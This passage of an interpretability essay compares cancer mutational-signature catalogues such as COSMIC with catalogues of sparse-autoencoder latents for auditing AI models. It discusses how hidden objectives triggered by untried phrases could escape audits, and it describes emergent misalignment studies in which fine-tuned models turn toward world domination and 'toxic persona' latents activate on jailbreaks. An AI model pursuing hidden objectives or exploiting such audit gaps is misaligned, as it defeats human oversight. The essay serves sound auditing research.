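Most dictionaries would fail the geneticists' rule, even with unlimited computing power. The rule requires a whole solution to be stable, and two large SAEs that differ only in their seed may share as few as 30% of their latents. A researcher who required an average stability of 0.80 would probably end up with a dictionary far too small to contain anything of interest to an auditor.

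The number of available tumours limits how many signatures a geneticist can extract, and patients with rare exposures are hard to find. Researchers who study models have an advantage here because they can run a model on as much text as they want, and can choose that text to make particular features appear more often or in new combinations.

### A true count or a stable subset

An audit catalogue probably doesn't need a true k. An identifier is useful if its latent reappears when researchers change the seed, the width, the training text or the number of active latents, and one latent can do this even if the rest of the dictionary changes. The 90% rule in mSigHdp is therefore a better guide than a rule that judges whole solutions. Maintainers could train a modest number of dictionaries with different settings and give identifiers only to latents that recur in nearly all of them. The settings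 should vary because a compound caused by one bad setting may recur in every dictionary trained with that setting.

COSMIC works without a definitive count. Geneticists who used the shorter list from the 2020 study had a common vocabulary, even though another program had found a longer list. COSMIC's list has continued to change, and SBS40, for example, was later split.

A catalogue built from a stable subset could also include both broad and narrow entries and record how they are related. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one appeared to be a narrower case of the other, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", or "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". An auditor might report separate exposures for a broad entry on evaluation awareness and a narrow one on mentions of a particular test. Comparisons between models would have to use the same level, since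 a broad entry and a narrow one would give different exposures even if the models were identical.

But a catalogue of only stable entries would make it hard to tell what is unusual about a model. Such a short list would leave thousands of ordinary features in the residual because they were too rare or too variable to qualify, and a hidden objective would be hard to pick out among them. The auditor could instead reconstruct the model's activations with a full dictionary, in which only the stable latents have permanent identifiers. The other latents would have temporary numbers, and nobody would compare them across models.

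More seriously, stability favours common features. In the 2013 simulations, signatures that caused less than 5% of the mutations were hard to recover, and Liu and colleagues found that both mSigHdp and SigProfilerExtractor tended to miss the less widespread ones. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency in SAE latents. A strict stability filter could therefore remove the rare entries that an audit needs.

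The second theorem of Peng and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. The share pᵢ depends on the text used to train the dictionary, so a feature that is rare on the web can be common in a specially chosen collection. Maintainers could train additional dictionaries on transcripts of safety tests, negotiations or attempts at deception, and apply the stability test within each collection. To do this, they need some idea of which texts to collect. If a hidden objective becomes active only in response to a phrase that nobody has thought to try, it will be rare in every collection, and changing the dictionary's width is unlikely to bring it into the catalogue.

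## What evidence admits an entry

A latent that reappears when researchers change the seed, the width and the training text is stable, but it could still be an artifact of the method, and its label could still be wrong. Geneticists have the same two doubts about every signature they extract. Most signature pages in COSMIC therefore include a short record of the evidence, under the heading "Acceptance criteria". The record covers whether the pattern is real separately from what causes it, because the evidence for one can be much stronger than for the other.

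### Reading an acceptance record

The record in COSMIC's *SBS7a* (2025), the page for one of the four signatures of ultraviolet light, is nearly complete. It begins with the study that identified the signature and the version of COSMIC that first included it. The next three lines concern the raw data:

- **Sequencing method.** Researchers found SBS7a in both exomes and whole genomes, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of either method.
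- **Variant callers.** These are the programs that decide which differences between a tumour's DNA and the patient's normal DNA are real mutations. Each program makes its own mistakes, so a pattern that appears with only one of them is suspect.
- **Sequencing centres.** A pattern that turns up in data from several centres probably doesn't come from one laboratory's machines or its handling of samples.

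Three more lines cover technical validation: "Orthogonal techniques", "Replicated in additional studies" and "Extended context enrichment". "Orthogonal techniques" means researchers confirmed the finding with a technology that works differently from the original. "Extended context enrichment" concerns the DNA beyond the two bases next to the mutation, and COSMIC leaves this line blank for SBS7a.

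The last lines give the proposed cause, the kind of support for it, and any experiment and the species used. A key lists three grades of evidence: validated evidence that a signature is real, unclear evidence, and evidence that it is an artefact.

The table compares this record with two from COSMIC: *SBS22c* (2026), a signature admitted in May 2026, and *SBS46* (2026), a possible sequencing artefact.

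| Line of the record | SBS7a | SBS22c | SBS46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing method | Exomes and genomes | Genomes | Exomes |
| Different variant callers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple sequencing centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replicated in additional studies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extended context enrichment | – | – | – |
| Proposed cause | Ultraviolet light | Aristolochic acid | Sequencing artefact |
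| Support for the cause | Experimental confirmation | Statistical association | Absent from later data |
| Experiment | Mouse | – | – |

Aristolochic acid, a plant toxin that causes cancers of the kidney and urinary tract, is the proposed cause of SBS22c. The evidence for SBS22c comes from a single preprint, which found the signature in kidney cancers and normal kidney tissue, mostly from Romania and Serbia. Something else that people in those places are exposed to could also explain this statistical association. Aristolochic acid is still a plausible cause because SBS22c is associated with SBS22a, which has much stronger evidence. COSMIC's *SBS22a* (2025) lists replication, an experiment, and cases in patients with known exposure to the toxin.

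COSMIC doesn't require replication, an experiment or a known cause for an entry. It lists one colorectal signature, identified by Islam and colleagues, with its cause given as "Unknown" and no replication or experiment. COSMIC describes its list as high-confidence signatures chosen by experts, and as neither exhaustive nor final. It sets no fixed threshold of evidence, but each record shows how much evidence an entry has, so users can decide how far to rely on it.

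COSMIC's experimental confirmation of SBS7a supports the cause it shares with SBS7b, SBS7c and SBS7d, but not the division of the original SBS7 into these four signatures. The evidence comes from *The genome as a record of environmental exposure*, a 2015 study that sequenced mouse cells after treatment with ultraviolet light, aristolochic acid or a chemical found in tobacco smoke. COSMIC cites the same study for SBS22a. The study predates the division of SBS7. SBS7a has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the old profile, but SBS7c and SBS7d have similarities of only 0.10. COSMIC also states that there is no evidence yet linking SBS7a to one particular kind of ultraviolet damage.

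Whenever a latent splits, maintainers of a feature catalogue would need new evidence for the narrower latents. If researchers have shown that a broad San Francisco latent affects a model's output, they still have to test the narrower Alcatraz latent separately.

### Why COSMIC keeps its artefacts

SBS46 was common in colorectal cancers from early releases of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American sequencing project, but absent from later releases. Researchers rejected SBS27 after inspecting its mutations by eye, according to COSMIC's *SBS27* (2025). SBS48 came from samples later blacklisted for poor sequencing data. In the 2020 study behind much of the current list, researchers extracted 67 substitution signatures and considered only 49 likely to be biological.

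SBS46 and SBS27 each have a "Yes" for variant callers, centres, orthogonal techniques and replication, one more "Yes" than SBS22c has. A technical fault can recur across laboratories if they share data or methods, so recurrence doesn't prove that a signature is biological. Researchers identified the artefacts by looking at the underlying mutations or noticing that the pattern disappeared when the data improved.

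COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures Update* (2019) announced that possible artefacts would stay in the list with a warning. A laboratory that extracts the same pattern can then recognise it as a known fault instead of reporting a discovery. A laboratory that fits signatures to a poor-quality sample can include the artefact in the fit, so that the software doesn't have to assign the false mutations to real signatures.

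A feature catalogue should keep its artefacts for the same reasons. The compound of "pet" and "dog", for instance, could pass a replication test across seeds, just as SBS46 passed its checks. An artefact entry could describe the compound and list the settings that produce it, so that another team doesn't submit it as a new feature.

### Exposing cells to known causes

Zou, Owusu and colleagues point out in *Validating the concept of mutational signatures with isogenic cell models* (2018) that tumours alone can't establish what causes a signature, because nobody controls what a patient is exposed to over a lifetime. Geneticists therefore apply a suspected cause to cells in the laboratory and compare them with otherwise identical cells that didn't receive it.

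The experiment with 79 suspected carcinogens mentioned earlier was of this kind. In *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019) exposed a single line of human stem cells to each agent, usually at a dose that killed 40% to 60% of them. Some chemicals damage DNA only after the body has processed them, so for 28 agents they also added rodent liver enzymes. Control cultures received the solvent or the enzymes without the agent. The researchers then grew colonies from single cells, so that all the cells in a colony would carry the founding cell's mutations, and sequenced the full genomes of 324 colonies.

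The controls were essential because cells acquire mutations just by growing in a dish. Even an untreated colony had about 245 substitutions. Kucab and colleagues called a pattern a signature only if the treated cells had significantly more mutations than the controls and a profile clearly different from the background. They also checked whether colonies given the same treatment agreed, and marked the signature as less certain if they didn't. Finally, they subtracted the background profile. These steps produced 53 substitution signatures from 41 of the 79 agents.

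The mutational profile from simulated sunlight had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the one in skin cancers, and the profile from one form of aristolochic acid had a similarity of 0.99 to the one in patients exposed to the toxin.

But a match doesn't prove that the agent caused a particular patient's mutations. Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, a chemical related to those in tobacco smoke, and one of its breakdown products also left profiles resembling the aristolochic acid signature in liver and kidney cancers, with similarities of 0.86 to 0.96. Kucab and colleagues think this is because all these chemicals attack the same DNA base, not because the patients had been exposed to dibenzo[a,l]pyrene.

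A mismatch between an experiment and a signature doesn't rule out the suspected cause. Geneticists had linked one COSMIC signature to the chemotherapy drug temozolomide, but the drug left a different pattern in an experiment on stem cells. Stem cells may repair the drug's damage differently from the brain tumours in which the link was found. An experiment shows what a cause does in one kind of cell at one dose, so the record needs to include the cell type and the dose.

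In *Dissecting mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures caused by replication errors*, Zou, Koh and colleagues (2020) disabled 42 genes involved in copying or repairing DNA, one at a time, and an unrelated gene as a control. They grew the cells for 15 days without adding a carcinogen or any other source of DNA damage, then sequenced 173 colonies.

Many of the colonies had few mutations, and a profile built from few mutations can differ from the control by chance. To allow for this, Zou and colleagues drew random samples of 50 to 10,000 mutations from the control profile and recorded how similar each was to the full profile. They counted a disabled gene as having a signature only if its profile was less similar to the control than random samples of the same size were. Nine genes passed this test. Weak signatures would probably have failed it, so the other 33 genes may still have small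 effects.

The results also show that a matching profile may not identify the responsible gene. Disabling any one of three mismatch repair genes, MLH1, MSH2 and MSH6, produced almost the same substitution profile, with a similarity of 0.99. A geneticist who finds that profile in a tumour can conclude that mismatch repair has failed but can't tell which of the three genes is responsible. Disabling UNG produced a profile with a similarity of 0.88 to signature 30, but Zou and colleagues rejected UNG as the likely source because earlier work had linked that signature to the loss of a different gene, NTHL1.

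### How SBS111 went unnoticed

Caution about new entries has a drawback, as a recent case in colorectal cancer shows. When geneticists extract an unfamiliar profile, they usually first try to explain it as a mixture of known signatures, which limits duplicates in the list. In an analysis of 802 colorectal tumours without obvious repair defects, a profile called SBS_D only just fitted such a mixture, and the researchers treated it as one.

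Kazachkova and colleagues returned to that profile, SBS_D, in *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer* (August 2026). The earlier analysis had treated it as part of a known signature of oxidative damage, and AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Hidden Mutational Process in Colorectal Cancer* describes how the team compared the two. SBS_D mutations mostly arose late in a tumour's development, while the known signature's were present from the early stages. SBS_D mutations were also scarce in DNA wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, whereas the known signature's mutations clustered near the spools.

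These comparisons added evidence missing from the mutation counts. Two processes can produce similar counts, but if SBS_D had been partly the known signature, it should have shared some of that signature's timing and location.

The team also extracted signatures separately from American, Swedish and British patients and found the pattern again. The three datasets contained 2,616 tumours in total, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal Overlooked Colorectal Cancer DNA Repair Breakdown Fingerprint*.

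The original analysis had excluded signatures that seemed biologically implausible in these tumours. When Kazachkova and colleagues allowed every COSMIC signature into the mixture, SBS_D resembled signatures of a faulty DNA-copying enzyme and of failed mismatch repair. The mixture was mathematically acceptable, but it made little biological sense because tumours with those faults normally have enormous numbers of mutations, and these did not.

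The pattern appears in roughly 10% of colorectal tumours without obvious DNA repair defects, and accounts for about a sixth of the mutations in those tumours. COSMIC has provisionally named it SBS111. Its cause is unknown, although there are hints of a subtle problem with copying or repairing DNA.

Auditors could check a doubtful latent in a similar way. If it looks like a mixture of two existing entries because its direction lies between theirs, they could test whether it activates at the same points in a transcript as those entries and whether the same earlier parts of the model drive it. If it differs on both counts, it deserves a closer look before anyone dismisses it as a duplicate.

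### An acceptance record for a model feature

Most of COSMIC's checks have a reasonable counterpart for latents.

| COSMIC's evidence | Counterpart for a latent |
|---|---|
| Exomes and genomes | Several collections of text |
| Different variant callers | Dictionaries with different seeds, widths and numbers of active latents |
| Multiple sequencing centres | Separately trained models, studied by independent teams |
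| Orthogonal technique | A method that doesn't use the dictionary, such as a probe |
| Association with a cause | A label that predicts activation on new text |
| Experimental confirmation | Intervention with controls, or a cause planted in training |

Earlier sections covered replication across seeds and models, so this section focuses on the last two rows. The new text used to test a label should include typical examples of the subject, unrelated passages and near misses. For a latent labelled "deception", near misses might include honest mistakes, fiction about liars and academic writing about fraud. If the latent also activates on these, the label is too narrow or wrong. If it stays inactive during many real attempts to deceive, an auditor can't treat its inactivity as evidence that deception is absent.

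Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give reasons to demand both such tests and evidence from interventions. They adopt a definition under which a part of a model represents a concept if it both activates when the concept is present in the input and, when manipulated, changes the concept's role in the output.

Ronge and colleagues then tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues using publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They found latents with sensible labels and steered the model, changing its output by adjusting a latent. But the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the adjustment and the context, and latents on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that researchers should prioritize reliably predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internal representations.

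The critics had no access to the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they assumed that results from Llama would apply to it. That assumption is a weak form of the universality that a shared catalogue needs, so the critique can't by itself show how well the original Claude latents work. It does show that a few striking examples are not enough to admit an entry. If steering works only in one layer and within a narrow range of strengths, the record should give the layer and the range, just as a genomic record should give the dose and cell type. If no setting works consistently across contexts, maintainers should leave the causal evidence field blank.

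Interventions also need controls. Adding a large vector to a model's activations can disrupt the model whatever the vector represents, so researchers should repeat the test with randomly chosen latents adjusted by a similar amount. They should also measure behaviour that the tested latent isn't supposed to affect. These controls serve the same purpose as the solvent in the carcinogen experiment and the unrelated gene in the repair experiment.

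Biology allows unusually demanding tests of labels, because experiments on real cells can show whether they are right. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. This produced an atlas of more than 107,000 latents. To label them, Kendiukhov compared the genes that activated each latent most strongly with five databases of known biology. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of latents matched at least one known category.

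In the first causal test, Kendiukhov set each of 50 richly labelled latents in one layer of Geneformer to zero and compared the effect on the model's predictions for genes covered by the label with the effect on other genes. The median latent affected the labelled genes 2.36 times as much as the others, and 12% of the latents affected them more than ten times as much. At least some of these latents therefore affected the model's predictions roughly as their labels suggested.

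The second test concerned transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Researchers had already reduced the activity of particular genes in real cells and measured the effects. Kendiukhov checked whether the latents responded specifically to each transcription factor's known targets, and they did for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the SAEs on cells from several tissues raised this to 5, so Kendiukhov attributes most of the problem to the models' representations rather than to which cells the SAEs were trained on. The models seem to have learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which genes control which.

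Setting a latent to zero shows whether the model uses it, while the data from real cells show whether it tracks the process a biologist wants it to track. A latent labelled "deception" could likewise matter to a model's predictions because it tracks stories about liars. To tell whether it also tracks deception by the model itself, auditors need cases where they know from other evidence that the model was deceiving someone.

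### The record for the "misaligned persona" latents

A good candidate for a catalogue entry comes from research on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may talk about dominating the world when asked about something unrelated.

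*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, traced this behaviour in GPT-4o to a small number of latents. The researchers fine-tuned the model on many narrow tasks and looked for latents that became more active in the misaligned versions. Latent 10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

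The SAE had been trained on the base model, before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. In the base model's training text, latent 10 activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, it activated on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to take on a different character. Because the two kinds of text look quite different, they support the label better than more examples of either kind would have.

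Other researchers repeated the work with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In each model, they picked ten latents that seemed relevant to misalignment from the 200 whose directions best matched the change in its activations. One Llama latent activated on jailbreaks that told the model to be evil, and a Qwen latent activated on fictional villains. Removing the ten latents from a single layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero, and kept the answers coherent.

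The record below combines the evidence from the three models. As in COSMIC, a dash means there is nothing to enter, not that a test failed.

| Line of the record | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text behind the labels | Training documents and chatbot conversations |
| Label tested on near misses | – |
| Same latent in dictionaries with other seeds | – |
| Other fine-tuning runs | Many narrow tasks for GPT-4o; three seeds each for Llama and Qwen |
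| Similar latents in other models | Yes, judging by their labels |
| Latents matched across models on the same text | – |
| Steering | Towards misalignment in all three models |
| Removal | Fewer misaligned answers in Llama and Qwen |
| Removal of random latents as a control | – |
| Harmless fine-tuning as a control | The same latents rise, but less |

As the last line shows, the team studying Llama and Qwen also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, and many of the latents linked to misalignment became more active there too. The increase was smaller than with bad advice, but larger than the team expected. This may be because chatbot training suppresses these latents and any further fine-tuning partly undoes the suppression. An auditor who compared only the original model with the misaligned one would have attributed the misaligned model's whole increase to the bad advice, much as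 a geneticist without controls would attribute to a carcinogen the 245 mutations that cells acquire anyway.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison designed to cancel out changes that come only from the subject of the fine-tuning. It ranks latents by change in activation and takes the 200 with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each subject area. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favouring latents that appear in several areas and those with labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or sarcasm.

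Choosing latents that recur across subject areas is sensible, but choosing them by label makes the labels useless as evidence, because researchers who look for sinister labels among hundreds of candidates will probably find some. The interventions can still provide evidence, but the record should include the number of candidates as well as the number chosen, as Kucab and colleagues did when they reported the 38 agents that left no substitution signature. A fairer test would compare the chosen latents with others of the same rank, using judges who don't know which is which.

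The evidence that these latents influence misaligned behaviour is good enough to justify an entry for each model. The evidence for a single entry covering GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen is much weaker, because it rests on similar descriptions of the latents. An "evil persona" latent and a "toxic persona" latent could activate on different text or have different effects. To test this, researchers could run the same passages through the models and compare where the latents activate, or attach the models to a shared dictionary. Labels transferred fairly well between the models in SharedSAE, so this is worth trying. Until this is tested, a catalogue could list the latents as related candidates, with about the same confidence as for SBS22c in COSMIC.

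### When the cause is part of the computation

A geneticist can apply a mutagen from outside the cell, and this is the most important difference between the two kinds of record. A researcher who exposes cells to an ultraviolet lamp knows the cause before seeing its mutational signature. For latent 10, the proposed cause is GPT-4o's representation of a toxic persona, which is part of the computation the researchers are trying to explain. They can't add it to the model independently of the latent.

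Researchers can add the latent's own direction to the model's activations. If the model then writes like a villain, they have learned what the direction does at that strength. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction in the same way when the latent becomes active without intervention. Similarly, a geneticist who wrote thousands of C>T changes into a genome would learn something about their effects, but not that ultraviolet light causes them.

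The repair experiments of Zou and colleagues are closer to interventions on a model, because the genes they disabled are part of the cell's own machinery. But biologists already knew those genes' sequences, and much about what their proteins do, without relying on the signatures. Researchers usually know a latent only by its direction, the text that activates it and the effects of changing it, so they have no separate description to check the label against.

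Researchers can control the text a model receives, which is one cause of latent activations. They can write a thousand prompts about safety tests and record which latents activate. But they can't control how the model represents the prompts, so the activations may still fit more than one label (the disjunction problem).

Training data is a better counterpart to a mutagen. Researchers who fine-tune one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on good advice know how the two differ, and can measure which latents change. This closely resembles the carcinogen experiment, with good advice in place of the solvent. It shows that the bad advice made a latent more active, but not what the latent represents, because bad advice might strengthen latents for carelessness, sarcasm or fiction as well as malice. Training a model to pursue a hidden objective that the researchers chose narrows the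 possibilities further.

Maintainers could therefore admit entries based on results that don't depend on the label. For the persona latents, one such result is that their activity rises more after training on bad advice than on good advice. Another is that removing them reduces misaligned answers in the models tested. Both results would still hold if "toxic persona" turned out to be the wrong description, so the catalogue could list that label separately as a hypothesis. COSMIC numbered SBS111 before anyone knew its cause, and maintainers could likewise number a latent before anyone knows what it represents.

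## When one entry is mistaken for another

An analysis can credit even a well-supported entry with activity that something else caused. Geneticists call this leakage, or bleeding. SBS3, the signature of homologous recombination deficiency, is well supported, but a laboratory that wrongly finds it in a patient may recommend a drug that won't work. An auditor who wrongly finds a "deception" entry active in a model could make an equally serious mistake. Adding one signature to the toy example shows how this happens.

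### A perfect fit with the wrong causes

The tumour in the earlier example had the counts (85, 50, 15), with 100 mutations from signature A = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 50 from signature B = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Suppose the reference list also contains a flatter signature, C = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the average of A and B.

| Mutation type | 100 from A | 50 from B | Total | 50 from A | 100 from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
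| 1 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Both explanations fit the tumour exactly, as do the mixtures between them, such as 75 from A, 25 from B and 50 from C. B's exposure could therefore be anything from 0 to 50. If B marked a failure of DNA repair and C a harmless effect of ageing, a doctor could not tell from the counts whether the patient's DNA repair had failed. Sequencing more of the genome wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

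Real signatures are not exact averages of one another, but flat ones come close enough that random variation in the counts can hide the difference. Medo, Ng and Medová (2024), in *A comprehensive comparison of tools for fitting mutational signatures*, measure flatness by

exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₉₆ ln p₉₆))

where the p's are the signature's 96 probabilities. The result is the effective number of mutation types in the signature. It is 1 if every mutation is of one type and 96 if all types are equally likely. (With three types, A scores 1.9 and C scores 2.6.) COSMIC's signatures range from 2.7 to 80.3, and the flattest of all is SBS3. Fitting programs made larger errors on flatter signatures, especially those that resembled other entries.

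Jiang, Wu and Rozen (2025), in *Benchmarking 13 tools for mutational signature attribution*, counted how many combinations of signatures could explain a real tumour's mutations. For each of 75 stomach cancers, they tried all of the million or so combinations of the 20 signatures that earlier researchers had found in them. They accepted a combination if its reconstruction had a cosine similarity above 0.969 to the tumour's mutation counts, the median in an earlier analysis of real tumours. The median stomach cancer had 11,189 acceptable combinations. Requiring every signature in a combination to explain at least 3% of the mutations cut the average to 447, but left 11 tumours with no acceptable combination.

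Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 stomach cancers, so they knew which signatures each one contained. The best-fitting combination of signatures under the 3% rule was correct for only 13 of them. On average, it missed about one true signature and included about one false one.

### Leakage between patients

The toy example concerns a single tumour, but leakage can also occur between tumours analysed together. Maura and colleagues extracted signatures from 52 cases of acute myeloid leukaemia. Two of the patients had developed the disease after platinum chemotherapy, and a platinum signature accounted for more than 30% of their mutations. The software also attributed some mutations in the other patients to this signature, although they had never had chemotherapy.

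Extraction describes every tumour using the same set of signatures. Once the software had learned the platinum signature from the two treated patients, it could use small amounts of that signature to improve the fit for everyone else. When Maura and colleagues left out those two patients, the signature disappeared. But the software had little chance of learning the signature without them, so the patients' treatment histories are better evidence that the software had wrongly assigned it to others.

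Maura and colleagues saw the same thing in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Signature 9 is a trace of AID, an enzyme that mutates antibody genes as immune cells mature in structures called germinal centres. Some of these leukaemias come from cells that have been through a germinal centre and others do not, but extraction assigned signature 9 to both groups. Maura and colleagues removed it from the second group either by refitting each tumour separately after the extraction or by extracting signatures from the two groups separately.

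Separate extraction relies on sorting the patients correctly. Rustad, Nadeu and colleagues (2021), in *mmsig*, later found a patient in the second group for whom signature 9 seemed to be real. It explained about 30% of the mutations (95% confidence interval 27% to 34%), and its characteristic peaks were visible in the counts. In this patient, 1.7% of positions in an antibody gene were mutated, just below the 2% cut-off for the first group. Chemical marks on the DNA also suggested that the cells had been through a germinal centre. A rule that signature 9 can't occur in the second group would have hidden this case.

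### The myeloma case

Leakage also occurs when the reference list is too long. The 30 multiple myeloma cases mentioned earlier are a good example because Maura and colleagues could compare the fitted signatures with other evidence about the tumours.

Extraction found five signatures. One combined signatures 1 and 5, whose mutations build up with age. Three matched signatures 2, 8 and 9, and the fifth, MM1, was new. Maura and colleagues then fitted all 30 COSMIC signatures to the same tumours with two popular programs. One, deconstructSigs, discards any signature that explains less than 6% of a tumour's mutations, but it still reported tobacco damage and a signature otherwise specific to the liver. The other, MutationalPatterns, had no such filter and reported small amounts of unlikely signatures, including ultraviolet damage, in every patient.

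Few people would believe that sunlight had caused mutations in bone marrow. A false match to Signature 3 (now called SBS3) was more dangerous because it was plausible. The signature is associated with loss of the repair genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, and another group had already used fitting to suggest that many myelomas had it. Both programs found it in these tumours, but extraction did not.

Maura and colleagues first tested whether signature 3 was needed to fit the mutations. Including it reduced the error by a statistically significant amount, as adding a signature often does, but the fit without it was about as good. When they removed it, most of its mutations were reassigned to signatures 5 and 8, which are also flat. When they used signature 3 in place of either of those, the fit became clearly worse. In the toy example, signature 3 would correspond to a C that isn't needed to explain the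 tumour's mutations.

They then looked for other signs of failed repair. BRCA loss also leaves characteristic deletions and rearrangements, and a classifier called HRDetect combines six such measurements, including signatures 3 and 8. Without signature 3, HRDetect classified none of the 30 tumours as deficient in repair. With both signatures, one tumour had a high score, but it lacked the deletions and rearrangements that BRCA loss should cause. The amount of signature 3 also didn't correlate with the HRDetect score across patients, although it should have if both reflected the same defect.

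HRDetect uses signature 3 as one of its inputs, so it was not a fully independent check, which is why the result without signature 3 matters. It was also developed on solid tumours, so it may be less reliable for a blood cancer. Still, the tests agree with each other and with the extraction, and Maura and colleagues reasonably concluded that signature 3 was a false positive in these patients.

Other researchers have probably made the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that reported SBS3 in nearly half of lung tumours from people who had never smoked, while HRDetect found repair deficiency in only 16% of the same tumours.

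### Shortlists, omission tests and sparsity

The simplest fix for an over-long list is to shorten it. When Maura and colleagues refitted the myelomas using only the signatures from the extraction, most of the implausible results disappeared. But the signatures that remain on a shortlist can still be mistaken for one another. Rustad and colleagues fitted eight signatures to 82 myeloma samples with three programs. By then, researchers had traced MM1 to melphalan, a chemotherapy drug. With their filters turned off, all three programs found MM1 in more than 90% of the samples from patients who had never taken the drug.

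A minimum exposure of 6% removed most of these false positives, but it also removed signatures that were present in small amounts. Rustad and colleagues' program, mmsig, instead leaves out each signature in turn and refits the tumour with the rest. If the cosine similarity falls by less than 0.01, the signature is a candidate for removal. The program drops the candidate that contributes least and repeats the process until no candidates remain. Signatures 1 and 5 are exempt because they occur in all human cells.

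In the toy example, the best fit without A is 150 mutations from C, which gives (67.5, 67.5, 15). The similarity falls from 1 to 0.97, so A stays. Leaving out only B doesn't lower the similarity, because C can replace it, and neither does leaving out only C. Leaving out both B and C lowers it to 0.92. The test therefore shows that A is present along with B or C, but not which one.

With this rule, mmsig found MM1 in none of the untreated patients, and the median similarity fell by only 0.005. But the rule also makes mmsig miss weak activity from flat signatures. In simulated tumours, mmsig always detected the distinctive signature 2 once it caused 4% of the mutations, but detected MM1 more than 95% of the time only when MM1 caused at least 12%.

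Jiang and colleagues use a statistical version of the omission test, based on

λ = 2 (log P(D | with the signature) − log P(D | without it))

where D is the tumour's counts and P is their probability under the best fit. A large λ means that the counts would be much less likely without the signature. The myeloma case shows why an analyst should also look at the size of the improvement, since signature 3 passed a significance test and was still unnecessary.

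Another approach, used by the program sigLASSO, is to penalise the use of many signatures during the fit. Medo and colleagues compared twelve fitting programs on simulated tumours. The table shows the share of mutations that three of these programs wrongly assigned in simulated stomach cancers with very few mutations, when given the whole COSMIC list.

| Program | To signatures found in stomach cancer | To signatures not found there |
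|---|---|---|
| SigsPack (simple least squares) | 17% | 56% |
| SigProfilerSingleSample | 21% | 27% |
| sigLASSO | 8% | 23% |

So SigsPack got nearly three quarters of the mutations wrong. sigLASSO made the fewest errors, partly because it left half of the mutations unassigned. With more mutations, SigsPack's and sigLASSO's errors fell towards zero, but SigProfilerSingleSample's did not.

The comparison complicates the case for shortlists. Restricting the list to signatures that occurred in the cancer type helped most programs, especially the simple ones, but in practice analysts have to guess which signatures those are. When Medo and colleagues built shortlists from the data, these helped with 100 mutations per tumour, but with 2,000 or more it was better to give a good program the full list. This doesn't really contradict Maura and colleagues, who had used older programs with weak filters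 or none.

An incomplete list was worse than an over-long one. Medo and colleagues simulated tumours in which two signatures missing from the list caused 20% of the mutations. No program could find the missing signatures, and most also spread those signatures' mutations over the remaining entries, creating false positives. An analyst who deletes an entry to prevent false positives may therefore cause others.

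Better software hasn't solved this problem. *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting* found in October 2026 that five current programs still disagreed, although some used different reference lists.

### Fitting common signatures before rare ones

A tumour's organ of origin gives analysts a better basis for a shortlist. Degasperi, Amarante and colleagues, in *A practical framework and online tool for mutational signature analyses*, described how signatures vary between organs, using 3,107 tumours from 21 organs. Degasperi, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Substitution mutational signatures in whole-genome-sequenced cancers in the UK population*, extended this to 18,640 tumours, including 12,222 from patients of Britain's National Health Service. They found that each organ has a few common signatures and many rare ones. According to Technology Networks' *Discovering and Categorizing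 Mutational Signatures From Cancer Whole Genomes*, a typical tumour has five common signatures. Rare ones occur in 5% to 15% of tumours, usually no more than one per tumour.

Their program, *FitMS*, uses this pattern. It first fits only the signatures common in the organ, then adds each rare signature on its own and refits. By default, a rare signature becomes a candidate only if it reduces the error by at least 15%, and the program accepts at most one. It also sets any exposure below 5% of the tumour's mutations to zero.

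If A and B were common in the toy example and C were rare, FitMS would fit the mutations perfectly with A and B and leave out C. That would usually be right, but it would be wrong for a tumour that had 50 mutations from A and 100 from C. Using this rule to resolve the ambiguity means assuming that the tumour is ordinary, which is sensible for most patients. Auditors have to be more careful with that assumption because they are often looking for something rare.

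Programs can also report how uncertain an exposure is. mmsig resamples the tumour's mutations 1,000 times, refits each time, and reports the middle 95% of the estimates as a confidence interval. Rustad and colleagues tested it on 47 leukaemia patients who had never had platinum chemotherapy. Its basic fit found the platinum signature in 21% of them, while deconstructSigs found it in 70%. Only one patient's interval excluded zero, with an estimate of 14.1% and an interval of 7.8% to 20.5%.

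That result was also false. Cells repair platinum damage more thoroughly on one strand of an active gene than on the other, so the mutations it causes are unevenly divided between the strands. This patient's mutations showed no such imbalance. A confidence interval of this kind measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, so it can't reveal that the list lacks the right entry. The strand test exposed the error by using information that the 96 counts leave out.

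### Absorption

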